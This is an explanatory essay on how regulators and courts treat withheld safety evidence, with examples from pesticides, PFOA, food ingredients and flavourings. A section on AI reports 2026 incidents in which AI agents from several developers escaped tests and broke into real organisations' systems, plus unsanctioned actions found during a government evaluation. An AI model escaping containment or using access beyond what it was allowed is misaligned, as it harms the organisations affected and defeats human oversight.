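Under a duty to disclose, buyers take silence to mean that the firm has not tested, so they put the risk at 10% and the untested product earns 81. If the firm tests, it has a 90% chance of earning 100 and a 10% chance of earning nothing, an average of 90, so the test is worth 9 to the firm.

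If disclosure is voluntary and 80% of firms have tested, buyers put the risk of a product with no disclosed result at 36%, and the product earns about 41. A firm that tests earns 100 if the result is good and can still earn 41 by hiding a bad one. The test is now worth 0.9 × (100 − 41), or about 53, so a firm whose test costs 15 would run it under voluntary disclosure but not under a duty to disclose.

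The test is worth running for society. Polinsky and Shavell show that, with the kind of demand assumed here, the information is worth twice as much to society as to the firm under a duty to disclose, so its value to society is 18. Voluntary disclosure would overcorrect, since firms would also run tests costing up to 53, and buyers would see only the good results. They prove that either system can be better overall, but could not find a simple rule for telling which.

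Their main results assume that firms do not pay for the harm they cause. If firms had to compensate every victim in full, buyers would not care about the risk, and the choice between the two systems would not matter. Firms would still want to know the risk to set their prices. Compensation is a weak substitute for a safety review when a producer could not afford to pay for the harm or when nobody can trace the harm to its product.

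A duty to test removes the problem, because a firm can no longer avoid a bad result by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require disclosure. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke.

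Companies must report developmental neurotoxicity studies, the kind Mie and Rudén examined, even when they were not required to run them. A company that runs one therefore risks having to report unfavourable results, while a competitor that doesn't test avoids that risk. An authority can reduce the competitor's advantage by using its power to order the test, so that the competitor can no longer excuse missing data by saying it never ran the study.

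The penalty for hiding a result also has to be large enough to deter it. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must pay damages, set at a multiple of the buyer's overpayment, if an investigator finds that it withheld information. If the chance of detection is one in four, damages of three times the overpayment cost the seller, on average, only three-quarters of what it gained, so withholding still pays. While that is the case, raising the multiple can even reduce disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the state would not have that effect, but the expected fine would still have to exceed the seller's gain.

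### Adverse inference in court

Courts have long drawn conclusions from missing evidence, a practice known as adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

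Modern courts are more careful about what they infer from missing evidence. Under the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), a judge may draw an inference against a party that does not call a witness who could be expected to have relevant evidence, but only if the other side has produced some evidence on the point, however weak. The judge draws no inference if the party gives a satisfactory reason for the witness's absence, and even a partly convincing reason can weaken the inference.

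The earlier calculation helps explain the requirement for some other evidence. When 80% of producers have tested, silence raises a 10% chance of harm to 36%. If an animal study or an accident report had already raised the chance to 30%, the same silence would raise it to 68%.

US federal courts are stricter about lost electronic records. Under a rule in force since 2015, a judge must find that the party that lost the records intended to deprive its opponent of them before telling a jury to presume they were unfavourable. Carelessness is not enough, because a careless party may lose good records as easily as bad ones. The economic argument has the same limit, since silence is informative only when someone who knew the result chose not to disclose it.

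### Penalty defaults

A legislature can also penalize silence without deciding what the silence means. In 1989 the American scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such a rule a "penalty default", which the better-informed party will want to escape by disclosing what it knows. Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken shaft, which was needed as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because nobody had told the carrier that a delay would stop the mill. The rule gives customers who risk unusual losses a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

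The "no data, no market" rule in REACH is similar in that it applies even to substances that nobody suspects are dangerous. Some regulators apply a milder version, judging a product as harshly as the rest of its chemical group until its producer supplies better data.

A penalty default can work where an adverse inference would be too weak. If only 20% of producers have tested, silence raises the chance of harm from 10% to 12%, which is too small a rise to justify believing that a particular product is dangerous. A law can still keep the product off the market until the producer tests it. But it would also keep out 720 safe products among the 820 whose producers stay silent. The rule is easier to defend if the producers of those safe products can run the test at a reasonable price and enter the market soon afterwards.

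If the penalty for withholding evidence is too mild, producers will accept it and stay silent. California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Many post the warning, which costs less than proving they don't need it. A penalty that is too harsh may lead small producers to abandon safe products because they cannot afford the tests.

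### When it is fair to hold silence against a producer

The case for an adverse inference is good when the reviewer knows that the study exists, the producer has it or can get it, and the reviewer has asked for it and offered to keep it confidential. The offer of confidentiality removes most innocent explanations for a refusal. If the producer still refuses without a convincing explanation, the reviewer can reasonably assume that the result is unfavourable.

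A reviewer cannot fairly draw the same conclusion about a producer that has never seen the result. If Syngenta never told the companies applying to renew abamectin about its study, a reviewer could not infer the study's findings from their silence. An authority could still refuse to renew the approval until it received the report, since the safety claim would lack support whoever was at fault. But it should demand the report from the company that holds it and give the applicants time to obtain it.

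Honest producers that have not tested also suffer when others are free to withhold results. In the earlier example, buyers assume these producers have a 36% chance of selling a harmful product, when the actual chance is 10%. An enforced duty to disclose would protect them, because a reviewer could then believe that a silent producer had no result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has no information, whereas the state can sometimes find out by compelling sworn testimony and issuing subpoenas. An outside evaluator without those powers should therefore be slower than a regulator to treat an AI developer's silence as proof of a bad result.

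Some producers cannot supply the evidence, for instance because no reliable test exists. A reviewer can infer nothing about the product from their silence, and a penalty default would not produce any information either. Grossman suggests that a seller who can't prove quality directly can show confidence by offering a full warranty. Similarly, a producer could agree to pay for any harm and set the money aside in advance. This would show some confidence in the product, but it would not replace the missing evidence if the harm could be severe or irreversible, and a reviewer could still limit the product's use.

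## How regulators discover that a study exists and was not submitted

To find out whether a company has a result it did not submit, regulators usually have to compare its dossier with another record of its studies.

### Comparing American and European files

*What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes one developmental neurotoxicity study that companies left out when they sought renewed EU approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. One of the companies had sponsored the study in 2001 to test a related salt, glyphosate-trimesium. The salt affected how much young rats moved.

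In 2023 Mie and Rudén checked whether this was an isolated case. They listed the developmental neurotoxicity studies of pesticides that companies had sent to the EPA, using an article co-authored by EPA staff, a toxicity database and collections of the agency's reviews. They excluded pilot studies and studies of substances that had no use in farming or no public EU dossier, which left 35 studies.

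They looked for each study in the most recent EU dossier. If it was missing, they searched assessment reports, records of expert meetings and EFSA's conclusions to see whether the authorities had obtained it some other way. Nine of the studies (26%) had been omitted, and they found no justification for any of the omissions. They also asked the Swedish Chemicals Agency about four of the nine substances, which were in products authorised in Sweden when the laboratories issued their reports. No sponsor had told the agency about the study.

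This method finds only studies that companies gave to the US authorities, so it misses any study withheld from both US and European regulators. The 26% figure may not apply to other kinds of test, since companies may be more likely to leave out a study that the rules do not routinely require. Mie has given paid expert testimony for a plaintiff in a lawsuit over another pesticide, chlorpyrifos, but anyone can check the count against the public dossiers.

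| Substance | Sponsor and year of report | Main finding in offspring | How EU authorities learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta, 2005 and 2007 | Delayed sexual maturation | Austria asked Syngenta for it, 2016–2018 | Lower safe intake levels, limits on some uses |
| Buprofezin | Unknown, about 2002 | Unknown | Researchers told EFSA, 2022 | EFSA asked for the study |
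| Ethoprophos | Bayer, 2004 | Raised activity in young males at every dose | EFSA noticed the gap, 2017 | Contributed to non-renewal, 2019 |
| Fenamidone | Bayer, 2005 | Lower body weight | Researchers told EFSA, 2022 | None; approval had already ended for other reasons |
| Fenamiphos | Probably Bayer, 2004 | Enzyme inhibition at the top dose only | Researchers raised it in a consultation, 2018 | No effect on the decision |
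| Fluazinam | ISK, 2005 | Delayed sexual maturation, lower brain weight | EFSA or the evaluating state found it by 2021 | Under review |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta, 2001 | Reduced activity | Researchers told EFSA, 2022 | Chemicals agency left it out of its hazard classification |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta, 2003 | Changes in brain structure at every dose | Somebody told Germany, about 2017 | Contributed to a reproductive hazard classification |
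| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical, 2007 | Lower body weight | Researchers told EFSA, 2022 | EFSA passed it on for the review |

Although the authorities had legal powers, they learned of five of the nine missing studies from two academics, Mie and Rudén. They found three themselves, and it is unclear who told them about the ninth.

An omitted study can escape notice, as one did in the dossier for the insecticide ethoprophos. EU authorities had considered eight studies of reproduction and development before they first approved ethoprophos in 2007. When another company, AMVAC, applied for renewal in 2016, its dossier summarised seven of them and omitted the developmental neurotoxicity study. By then the EPA had concluded that the study showed effects at every dose.

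AMVAC asked the authorities to waive any requirement for a developmental neurotoxicity study of fenamiphos, although such a study had existed since 2004. EFSA later obtained the study and found no effects on brain development, so a reviewer who had inferred such effects from the omission would have been wrong.

Getting the full report also lets the authority reach its own conclusion. Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's interpretation with an authority's in six cases. In four, the authority chose a lower figure than the laboratory for the highest dose without harmful effects.

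### The companies' defence

Syngenta told a European Parliament hearing in July 2023 that it had not submitted its studies because they were not mandatory and, in its judgement, contained nothing new. Vietnam Agriculture's *‘Outrageous’: MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023), a Guardian reprint, quotes the company as saying it had "nothing to hide". It is hard to accept that the abamectin studies contained nothing new, because EFSA used them to set safe exposure levels for consumers and operators, according to an agency spokesperson quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, also a Guardian reprint.

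Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* defends the company substance by substance. Bayer applied for approval of ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, before the two studies that the US required were complete. Bayer says that the later results added nothing that could change the assessment, and that it gave AMVAC all its studies when it sold the products in 2010. It also says that EU rules did not require the fenamidone study and that it told the authorities the study existed.

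Bayer's point about timing is reasonable for the original applications. It does not explain why the studies were missing from the 2016 renewal dossiers, but AMVAC submitted those, and if Bayer did hand over the studies, AMVAC bears more of the responsibility. Timing does not explain the omission for fenamidone either, because Bayer itself applied for renewal about eight years after the laboratory finished its report.

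The legal disagreement is about who decides whether a study matters. Bayer argues that after submitting a dossier, a company only has to report new results that suggest the product no longer meets the approval criteria. Mie and Rudén think the law leaves that judgement to the authorities. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) takes the view in its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* that manufacturers should submit all available studies. A company that considers a study irrelevant can submit a justification explaining why, but none of the companies told the Guardian that it had submitted such a justification.

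Claire Bury, a senior European Commission official, told the hearing that the Commission believed the companies had breached their legal obligations. She also said none of the studies would have been decisive. Both statements can be true of abamectin. The EU renewed its approval but set stricter limits, and a study can matter a good deal to farm workers without changing the decision to allow the product.

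No EU country is known to have fined a company for withholding such a study, according to Vietnam Agriculture. National governments, not the Commission, have the power to impose penalties. In the United States, the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to withholding safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million for it.

### Fluazinam and other developments up to 2026

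Fluazinam, a fungicide for potatoes and apples, became the most serious of the nine cases after the authorities had received the study. Stockholm University's *Scientists warn* (2026) describes a preprint in which Mie and Rudén reanalyzed the 2005 report. They found that the testing laboratory had made six false statements about statistical results, which together hid harmful effects on the brains of rat offspring. In the same data, they found significant changes in brain weight and brain dimensions.

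The manufacturer kept the report from EU authorities for 15 years, and when the authorities then reviewed it, they missed the errors. When the researchers warned them of signs of harm, the authorities went back to the manufacturer's figures and neither ran nor requested a better analysis. Mie believes the EU would probably never have approved fluazinam if the laboratory had reported its results correctly. This assumes the manufacturer would also have submitted the results, since the authorities approved the fungicide in 2008 without seeing the study.

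EFSA has since asked Austria's food safety agency to recheck the statistics and the original data, with conclusions due in the first quarter of 2027. The manufacturer, ISK, said it could not comment without seeing the new analysis and that it trusted the existing procedures, according to *Traži se hitna zabrana jednog pesticida u EU-u* on the Croatian news site tportal. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, calls the case fraud in *Fraud scandal in EU pesticide approval system* and wants member states to suspend fluazinam products at once. The new analysis identifies false reporting, but that alone does not show that anyone intended to deceive.

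The fluazinam work is part of a wider review. Extrakt's *Companies have downplayed harmful effects of biocides* reports that Mie and Rudén planned to spend three years checking about 40 developmental neurotoxicity studies for incomplete or misleading reporting. The researchers could obtain the study reports because a 2021 change in the law let the public request them. The article seems to use "biocides" to mean farm pesticides, and it describes no separate investigation of disinfectants or other products that EU law calls biocides.

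Buprofezin, another of the nine substances, was banned from the market at the end of September 2026, according to PAN Europe's *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026). The group describes it as an endocrine disruptor, a substance that interferes with hormones, but does not link the ban to the missing study.

### Registering studies before they start

Since 27 March 2021, Regulation 2019/1381 has given EFSA a record of studies that does not depend on what companies later choose to submit. The process works in four steps:

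1. A company that commissions a study to support an application notifies EFSA of its title and scope, the laboratory, the start date and the planned completion date. It must do so before the study starts.
2. A laboratory in the EU separately notifies EFSA of the same study and names the company that ordered it.
3. The company submits its dossier, and officials compare the studies in it with the notifications. For pesticides, the member state evaluating the dossier makes this check, using information that EFSA supplies.
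4. If the two lists differ, the company must give a valid justification or face a delay.

The penalty depends on the mismatch. If the dossier contains a study that the company never notified, the application is invalid. The company can notify the study and apply again, but officials wait six months before checking the new application. This discourages a company from running several studies in secret and submitting the best one.

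The application is also invalid if the company notified a study and then left it out. The company has to submit the missing study and then wait six months. If EFSA discovers only during the assessment that a notified study is incomplete, the deadline for its opinion is suspended until six months after the full data arrive.

EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023) makes the evaluating member state responsible for applying these consequences to pesticides. Member states receive information from the database only on a strict need-to-know basis, partly because competitors could use a list of a company's current studies to work out what it plans to sell.

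Early experience suggests that officials enforce the notification rules, though often for lateness. NutraIngredients (2023) examined 19 applications for novel foods, which are foods without a significant history of use in the EU. EFSA had terminated 10 of them, all for breaching the notification rules, including 6 in which the company had notified a study late. If officials excused every delay, a company could wait for a study's result before deciding whether to notify it, although a late notification does not mean that the company was hiding a bad result.

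Even a study's start date can be unclear. In EFSA's *Feedback from Member States* (2024), Germany asked whether a study starts when its director signs the plan, when an auditor checks the plan or when the experiment begins. Even an honest applicant could lose six months by picking the wrong date.

### What the EU register misses

The register does not cover studies that companies commissioned before March 2021, and those will remain the main evidence on pesticides for years. Mie and Rudén counted 318 approved substances, excluding microorganisms and low-risk products. Only four of the 318 were first approved in the previous five years. Companies generally reuse their old studies when they renew an approval. All nine missing studies date from 2001 to 2007, so the register would not have revealed any of them.

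The EU notification system may also miss new studies that a company runs for another country. The duty to notify covers studies that support an EU application, while Syngenta says it ran its abamectin studies for the US authorities. Separate dossier rules would still require the company to report such a study when it applied in the EU, but EFSA would have no earlier notification to compare with the dossier. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify EFSA only where an international agreement provides for it.

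Mie and Rudén propose using laboratory inspections to find older studies. Laboratories that test chemicals for regulators must follow a quality system called Good Laboratory Practice, and government inspectors can already examine their lists of current and finished studies. Officials could compare those lists with EU dossiers, then ask for anything missing. This would find studies that companies had shown to no regulator and tests they had stopped before the final report. A comparison with the EPA's files would be simpler and could come first.

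Regulators can also reduce the penalties for companies that disclose studies late. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies limited penalties, capped at $1 million each, if they searched their files and handed over reports that US law had required them to submit earlier. The companies submitted more than 10,000 reports. The EU could make a similar offer for pre-2021 studies, with a firm deadline and much larger fines for anything that officials found afterwards. The drawback is that companies that had obeyed the law would see others punished only lightly for breaking it.

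### DuPont and the duty to report substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act also requires companies to report evidence of risk without waiting for an application. A company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the EPA immediately, unless it knows that the agency already has the information.

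DuPont used PFOA, a long-lasting synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found the chemical in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. In the mid-1980s it detected PFOA in public water supplies near the plant. By 1991 it knew that the level in local water exceeded its own guideline for safe community exposure. According to the EPA, DuPont should have reported this information but did not.

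The evidence came out through a lawsuit brought by Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained the company's internal documents through the courts. In March 2001, Bilott sent the EPA and other authorities a letter and supporting documents totaling 972 pages. The EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004, 23 years after the blood tests.

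DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Together these came to less than 1% of its net income that year, which was about $2 billion. The EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over its Teflon business, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 injury claims over PFOA.

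Section 8(e) covers results that a company obtains at any time, including results about old products and from tests that no regulator ordered. But the company decides whether the information points to a substantial risk. If it decides wrongly or dishonestly, the agency has no list showing that anything is missing. The EU register avoids that problem because a company must report a study to it before anyone knows the result.

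### Food ingredients that companies can approve themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not know that some food ingredients exist, let alone that they have been studied. Since 1958 the law has required the FDA to approve food additives before sale, but it exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies for the exemption, often with the help of experts it pays, and start selling it without telling the FDA.

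The company may send the FDA a voluntary notice instead. The agency usually replies that it has no questions, or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. If the review is going badly, the company can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice. The agency does so and publishes a letter recording the request. The letter does not ban the ingredient, and the company can still rely on its own conclusion.

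Companies that choose to send the FDA a notice must discuss any data that appear to contradict their conclusion, even if the data are unpublished, but notice is voluntary, and without it a company doesn't have to show the FDA anything in advance.

In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be sold based on undisclosed safety decisions. It could search only for companies that advertised their ingredients, so the true number could be higher.

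The FDA may learn of an ingredient only after people fall ill. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported illness after eating a frozen lentil product made by Daily Harvest, and the company identified tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient, as the likely cause. The FDA did not confirm the link, but it reviewed the available evidence and concluded in 2024 that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe, which made it an unapproved additive.

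Supporters of the exemption argue that it spares the FDA from reviewing familiar ingredients such as vinegar. A federal court also upheld the voluntary system in 2021. But companies could be required to notify the FDA without having to wait for approval. A short notice of each new ingredient, its use and the studies behind it would let the FDA choose which ingredients to examine.

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending the option of self-approval without notice. The federal regulatory agenda published that September listed a proposed rule to make notices mandatory, with a target proposal date of October 2025. Even if the proposal is published, companies can keep using the voluntary system until a final rule takes effect.

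### How undisclosed evidence about AI comes out

An AI regulator has no equivalent of the EPA's files or EFSA's register to compare with a developer's safety report. It usually learns about undisclosed evidence when someone inside the company speaks up or something goes wrong in public.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without prior approval from the joint safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The missing evidence was the board's review, which should have come before the test. Nobody outside the two companies could have noticed it was missing, because the public did not know the test was happening.

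Employees who report a withheld study take a risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The European AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, which should help staff who know about it. Even a protected whistleblower may have seen only part of the evidence, so a regulator still needs the underlying documents.

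Several incidents in the summer of 2026 became public by other routes. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay by harmoniousdiscourse on the disclosures, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own and had escaped from a test.

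OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without knowing about the incidents, so a duty to disclose known incidents would not have revealed them before the search.

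Another set of events came out almost by accident. During a British government evaluation that began on 25 July, testers identified 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models. OpenAI disclosed that two involved its own models and the rest involved those of another developer, which it did not name. The essay points out that this developer escaped the bad publicity that OpenAI and Anthropic received. A company watching this would have learned that keeping quiet can spare it bad publicity.

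By early August, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported no comparable failures, and the essay warned against treating their silence as evidence of either safety or concealment. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN, August 2026; *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, September 2026).

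A voluntary disclosure also gives the developer the first chance to interpret the evidence. Anthropic initially described its three cases as operational failures, not alignment failures, meaning that the models' own aims and conduct were not the problem. In its fuller review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic covered a fourth case and concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less favourable conclusion, but outsiders had relied on the earlier one for weeks.

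harmoniousdiscourse claims that no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose anything. This is plausible for California, whose definition of a reportable incident depends largely on death, injury or major damage. It is less certain in Europe, where the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Whether a break-in that caused little lasting damage counts as serious is open to argument, particularly if the model was never on sale.

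Neither the AI Act nor the state laws on advanced AI require developers to register safety evaluations of general-purpose models before running them. The closest rule in the AI Act covers systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. A company testing such a system in real-world conditions before release must generally register the trial and have an authority approve the plan. The rule does not apply to a developer testing in its own laboratory whether a general-purpose model can help someone build a weapon.

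A register of AI evaluations could follow the basic design of the EU food system. Before each evaluation, the developer would record the model version, the ability or safeguard under test, the evaluator and the expected completion date. The AI Office could then compare the entries with the Model Report and ask about anything missing. Registering every run would be pointless, since developers run far more tests than pesticide companies do and many are quick checks during training. Regulators would have to limit the duty to evaluations that could affect a decision to release or use a model, and define that limit precisely enough that a developer could not relabel a bad result as an informal check.

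## Judging a whole group when data on its members are missing

A reviewer who cannot get a result on one product may have results on similar ones. Regulators may apply a group default, presuming that every member of a group shares a hazard until a producer shows that its own product does not, so missing data count against the producer. Alternatively, a producer may propose read-across, asking regulators to accept data on a related substance in place of a missing test. If they accept, the producer never has to supply the missing data.

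### How the EU sorted its flavourings

EU food law covers more than 2,000 flavouring substances, many used in tiny amounts. According to EFSA's *Flavourings*, the agency grouped substances that have similar structures and that the body breaks down in similar ways, then assessed each group in a single opinion. In the first stage, EFSA reviewed 2,067 substances, found no safety concern for 1,667 and asked manufacturers for more data on about 400.

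One group, FGE.19, contained 360 substances that either had a particular reactive arrangement of carbon and oxygen atoms or could turn into substances that did. Chemists treat this arrangement as a structural alert for genotoxicity, the ability to damage DNA. According to *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 208 Revision 3 (FGE.208Rev3)* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2019), EFSA's expert panel divided the group into subgroups by structure and consulted computer models that predict genotoxicity. It refused to clear a substance solely on a prediction that it was not genotoxic, because the panel doubted that the models had been tested well enough on this type of chemical.

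The panel wanted laboratory tests for most subgroups. To avoid testing every member, it used expert judgement to choose representative substances, considering the length and branching of the carbon chain, how readily the substance dissolves in fat, and any other reactive parts of the molecule.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 872/2012* (2012) let companies sell substances whose evaluations were unfinished. It put them on the EU's list of permitted flavourings, each marked with one of four footnotes. Footnote 1 marked substances that EFSA still had to finish evaluating. Footnotes 2, 3 and 4 gave producers until the end of December 2012, June 2013 or December 2013 to submit more data. EFSA had nine months to evaluate what it received, and the European Commission would withdraw a substance from the list if the data did not arrive.

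Companies could go on selling footnoted flavourings, and the Commission justified this partly by the need for legal certainty about products already on the market. The law therefore permitted substances that EFSA still treated as unresolved. In its *List of flavouring substances*, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland tells companies that substances still under evaluation "are considered safe". This goes too far for a substance whose evaluators have asked for more genotoxicity data, although EFSA noted that such a request does not necessarily mean there is a risk.

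### What happened to subgroup 2.2

Subgroup 2.2 of FGE.19 contained three aldehydes and seven substances that can turn into aldehydes of that kind. EFSA chose one of the aldehydes, p-mentha-1,8-dien-7-al (better known as perillaldehyde), to represent all ten. Perillaldehyde occurs naturally in the peel of some citrus fruits.

In 2012 the flavouring industry submitted tests of perillaldehyde on bacteria and mammalian cells. In March 2013 the panel concluded that there was still cause for concern and asked for an animal study. The industry supplied a rat study that combined two tests. A micronucleus test looked for stray pieces of chromosome in bone marrow cells, and a Comet assay looked for broken DNA in the liver and duodenum. The Comet assay was positive in the liver, according to *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 208 Revision 2 (FGE.208Rev2)* (Silano, Bolognesi and colleagues,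 2017). On 24 June 2015 the panel concluded that perillaldehyde was genotoxic in living animals and that the nine substances it represented were therefore a potential safety concern.

The Commission used an urgency procedure to remove perillaldehyde from the list on 1 October 2015. Companies had added so little of it to food that the Commission saw no immediate danger, and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1760* (2015) let shops sell existing stock until its expiry date.

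Four more members followed in April 2016. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/637* (2016) gives the representative's result as the reason. Younes and colleagues add that the industry no longer supported these four, so no company was offering tests that might have cleared them.

Producers supported the remaining five and began testing them individually. In July 2016 the Commission kept them on the list but changed their conditions of use. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1244* (2016), the aim was "to better reflect the current real uses" while EFSA assessed the new data. Such a limit stops use from growing but may do little to reduce how much people already eat.

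In March 2017 the panel ruled out genotoxicity for four of the five substances, and in September it found no safety concern at their estimated intakes. The exception was myrtenal, which had passed a test on bacteria but gave unclear results in two micronucleus tests on human blood cells. In the second, after long exposure, damage rose slightly at the lowest and highest concentrations but did not follow a trend. After short exposure there was a trend, but no concentration differed significantly from the control. The panel called the result equivocal and said the applicant had not investigated it adequately.

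In 2018 the industry submitted another bacterial test and the same kind of combined animal study that had revealed the problem with perillaldehyde. Myrtenal passed, and that December the panel ruled out the genotoxicity concern. A further EFSA opinion in 2020 found that myrtenal raised no safety concern. The Commission did not amend the list until September 2022, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/1465* (2022), which covers all five substances. The new entry for one of them, reproduced in Food Compliance International's *Modification of the list of certain flavoring substances* (2022), has no footnote or restriction.

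### How well the group default worked

Perillaldehyde turned out to be a poor guide to the relatives that producers tested, since all five passed. Their results do not clear the four untested relatives. If 45% of such substances were genotoxic, the chance of five clean results in a row would still be about 5%:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

This calculation also assumes that the five were a random sample, but companies probably paid to test the substances they sold most or expected to pass. Removing the other four was therefore reasonable and probably did little harm, because no company thought them worth testing.

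Regulators can also clear a whole group through its representatives. In March 2014 EFSA could not rule out safety concerns about the two substances representing the 20 members of another group, FGE.203. The Commission limited the use of all 20 in 2017. New data on the group ruled out genotoxicity in 2018, and by the following summer EFSA had found no safety concern for any of the 20.

In a third group, FGE.216, the representative substance left cells with the wrong number of chromosomes in cell tests, but animal studies were inconclusive. Food Compliance International's *Commission removes the flavouring substance 4-methyl-2-phenylpent-2-enal* (2025) reports that the Commission first restricted this substance, then removed it in January 2025 because nobody had ruled out the concern. According to the European Commission, producers withdrew their applications for two other members of the group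 without submitting the required data.

The weakest part of the system was its deadlines. In September 2022 *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/1466* (2022) removed 22 flavourings whose producers had failed to submit the required data and withdrawn their applications. Thirteen of the 22 carried footnote 2, which had set a deadline of 31 December 2012, so they stayed on the permitted list for almost ten years after the deadline. A company that can keep selling while it decides whether to run a test has little reason to hurry, though some delay is unavoidable when an unclear result leads to another test, as it did with myrtenal. The footnotes lacked the pressure of a penalty default, which leaves a silent producer worse off from the start.

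The work continued in 2026. *Update on the FAF WG on Flavourings* (Martino, 2026) lists footnoted substances among EFSA's current tasks, under the "old evaluation Procedure". In June, EFSA accepted eight more substances for evaluation, all from group FGE.74 (EFSA, *66th FAF Panel meeting*, 2026). It had also adopted a new opinion on FGE.216 by the end of that month.

It is harder to say how many footnotes remain. Smeraldi (2026), in *Food Additives and Flavourings (FAF) Panel Workplan 2026-2027*, counts seven evaluations of already permitted flavourings. One evaluation can cover several substances, and the category also includes reviews of flavourings that have no footnote. EFSA's workload figures therefore do not give the number of remaining footnotes, though it is certainly far below the original 400 or so.

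### Thresholds for untested substances

A regulator can also group substances by how much of them people consume, using the threshold of toxicological concern. This is a default exposure limit for a substance with little or no toxicity data. Experts consider harm unlikely below this limit, based on what they know about other chemicals.

The most widely used thresholds come from Munro, Ford and colleagues, who in 1996 collected animal studies of 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three structural classes. For each class they found a dose so low that only 5% of the chemicals had an effect level below it. They then divided this dose by an uncertainty factor of 100 and multiplied it by a body weight of 60 kg. For the most worrying class, the dose was 0.15 mg per kilogram of body weight per day:

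0.15 mg/kg × 60 kg ÷ 100 = 0.09 mg, or 90 micrograms per person per day

The limit for the least worrying class is 1,800 micrograms. A producer whose substance stays below the limit for its class may need few further tests, although a small share of chemicals in any class will be more toxic than the limit assumes.

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises governments worldwide, also used a much lower threshold of 1.5 micrograms a day, based on an analysis of known carcinogens. *Scientific Opinion on Flavouring Group Evaluation 73, Revision 4 (FGE.73Rev4)* (Silano, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2017) describes how JECFA applied this threshold at the last step of its procedure, to flavourings with too few data to pass any earlier step. If people consumed less than the threshold, the committee expected no safety concern.

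EFSA's panel declined to use this threshold, following the position of the EU's earlier Scientific Committee on Food. The panel has concentrated on genotoxicity, and if cell tests show a warning sign, it generally will not put a substance through its procedure until the producer supplies more data. JECFA's last step would work against that policy, because a substance could pass it without the producer supplying the missing studies. The argument for JECFA's approach is that a test costs the same however little of a substance people eat, and testing a more widely used flavouring might reveal more for the same money and number of animals.

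EFSA accepts such thresholds in some cases. Its flavouring procedure uses the thresholds for structural classes. In 2026 it also used the approach to assess the safety of traces of kaurenoic acid, an impurity in some food additives, despite its concern that the acid may be genotoxic in living animals. Unlike a flavouring, an impurity is not added on purpose.

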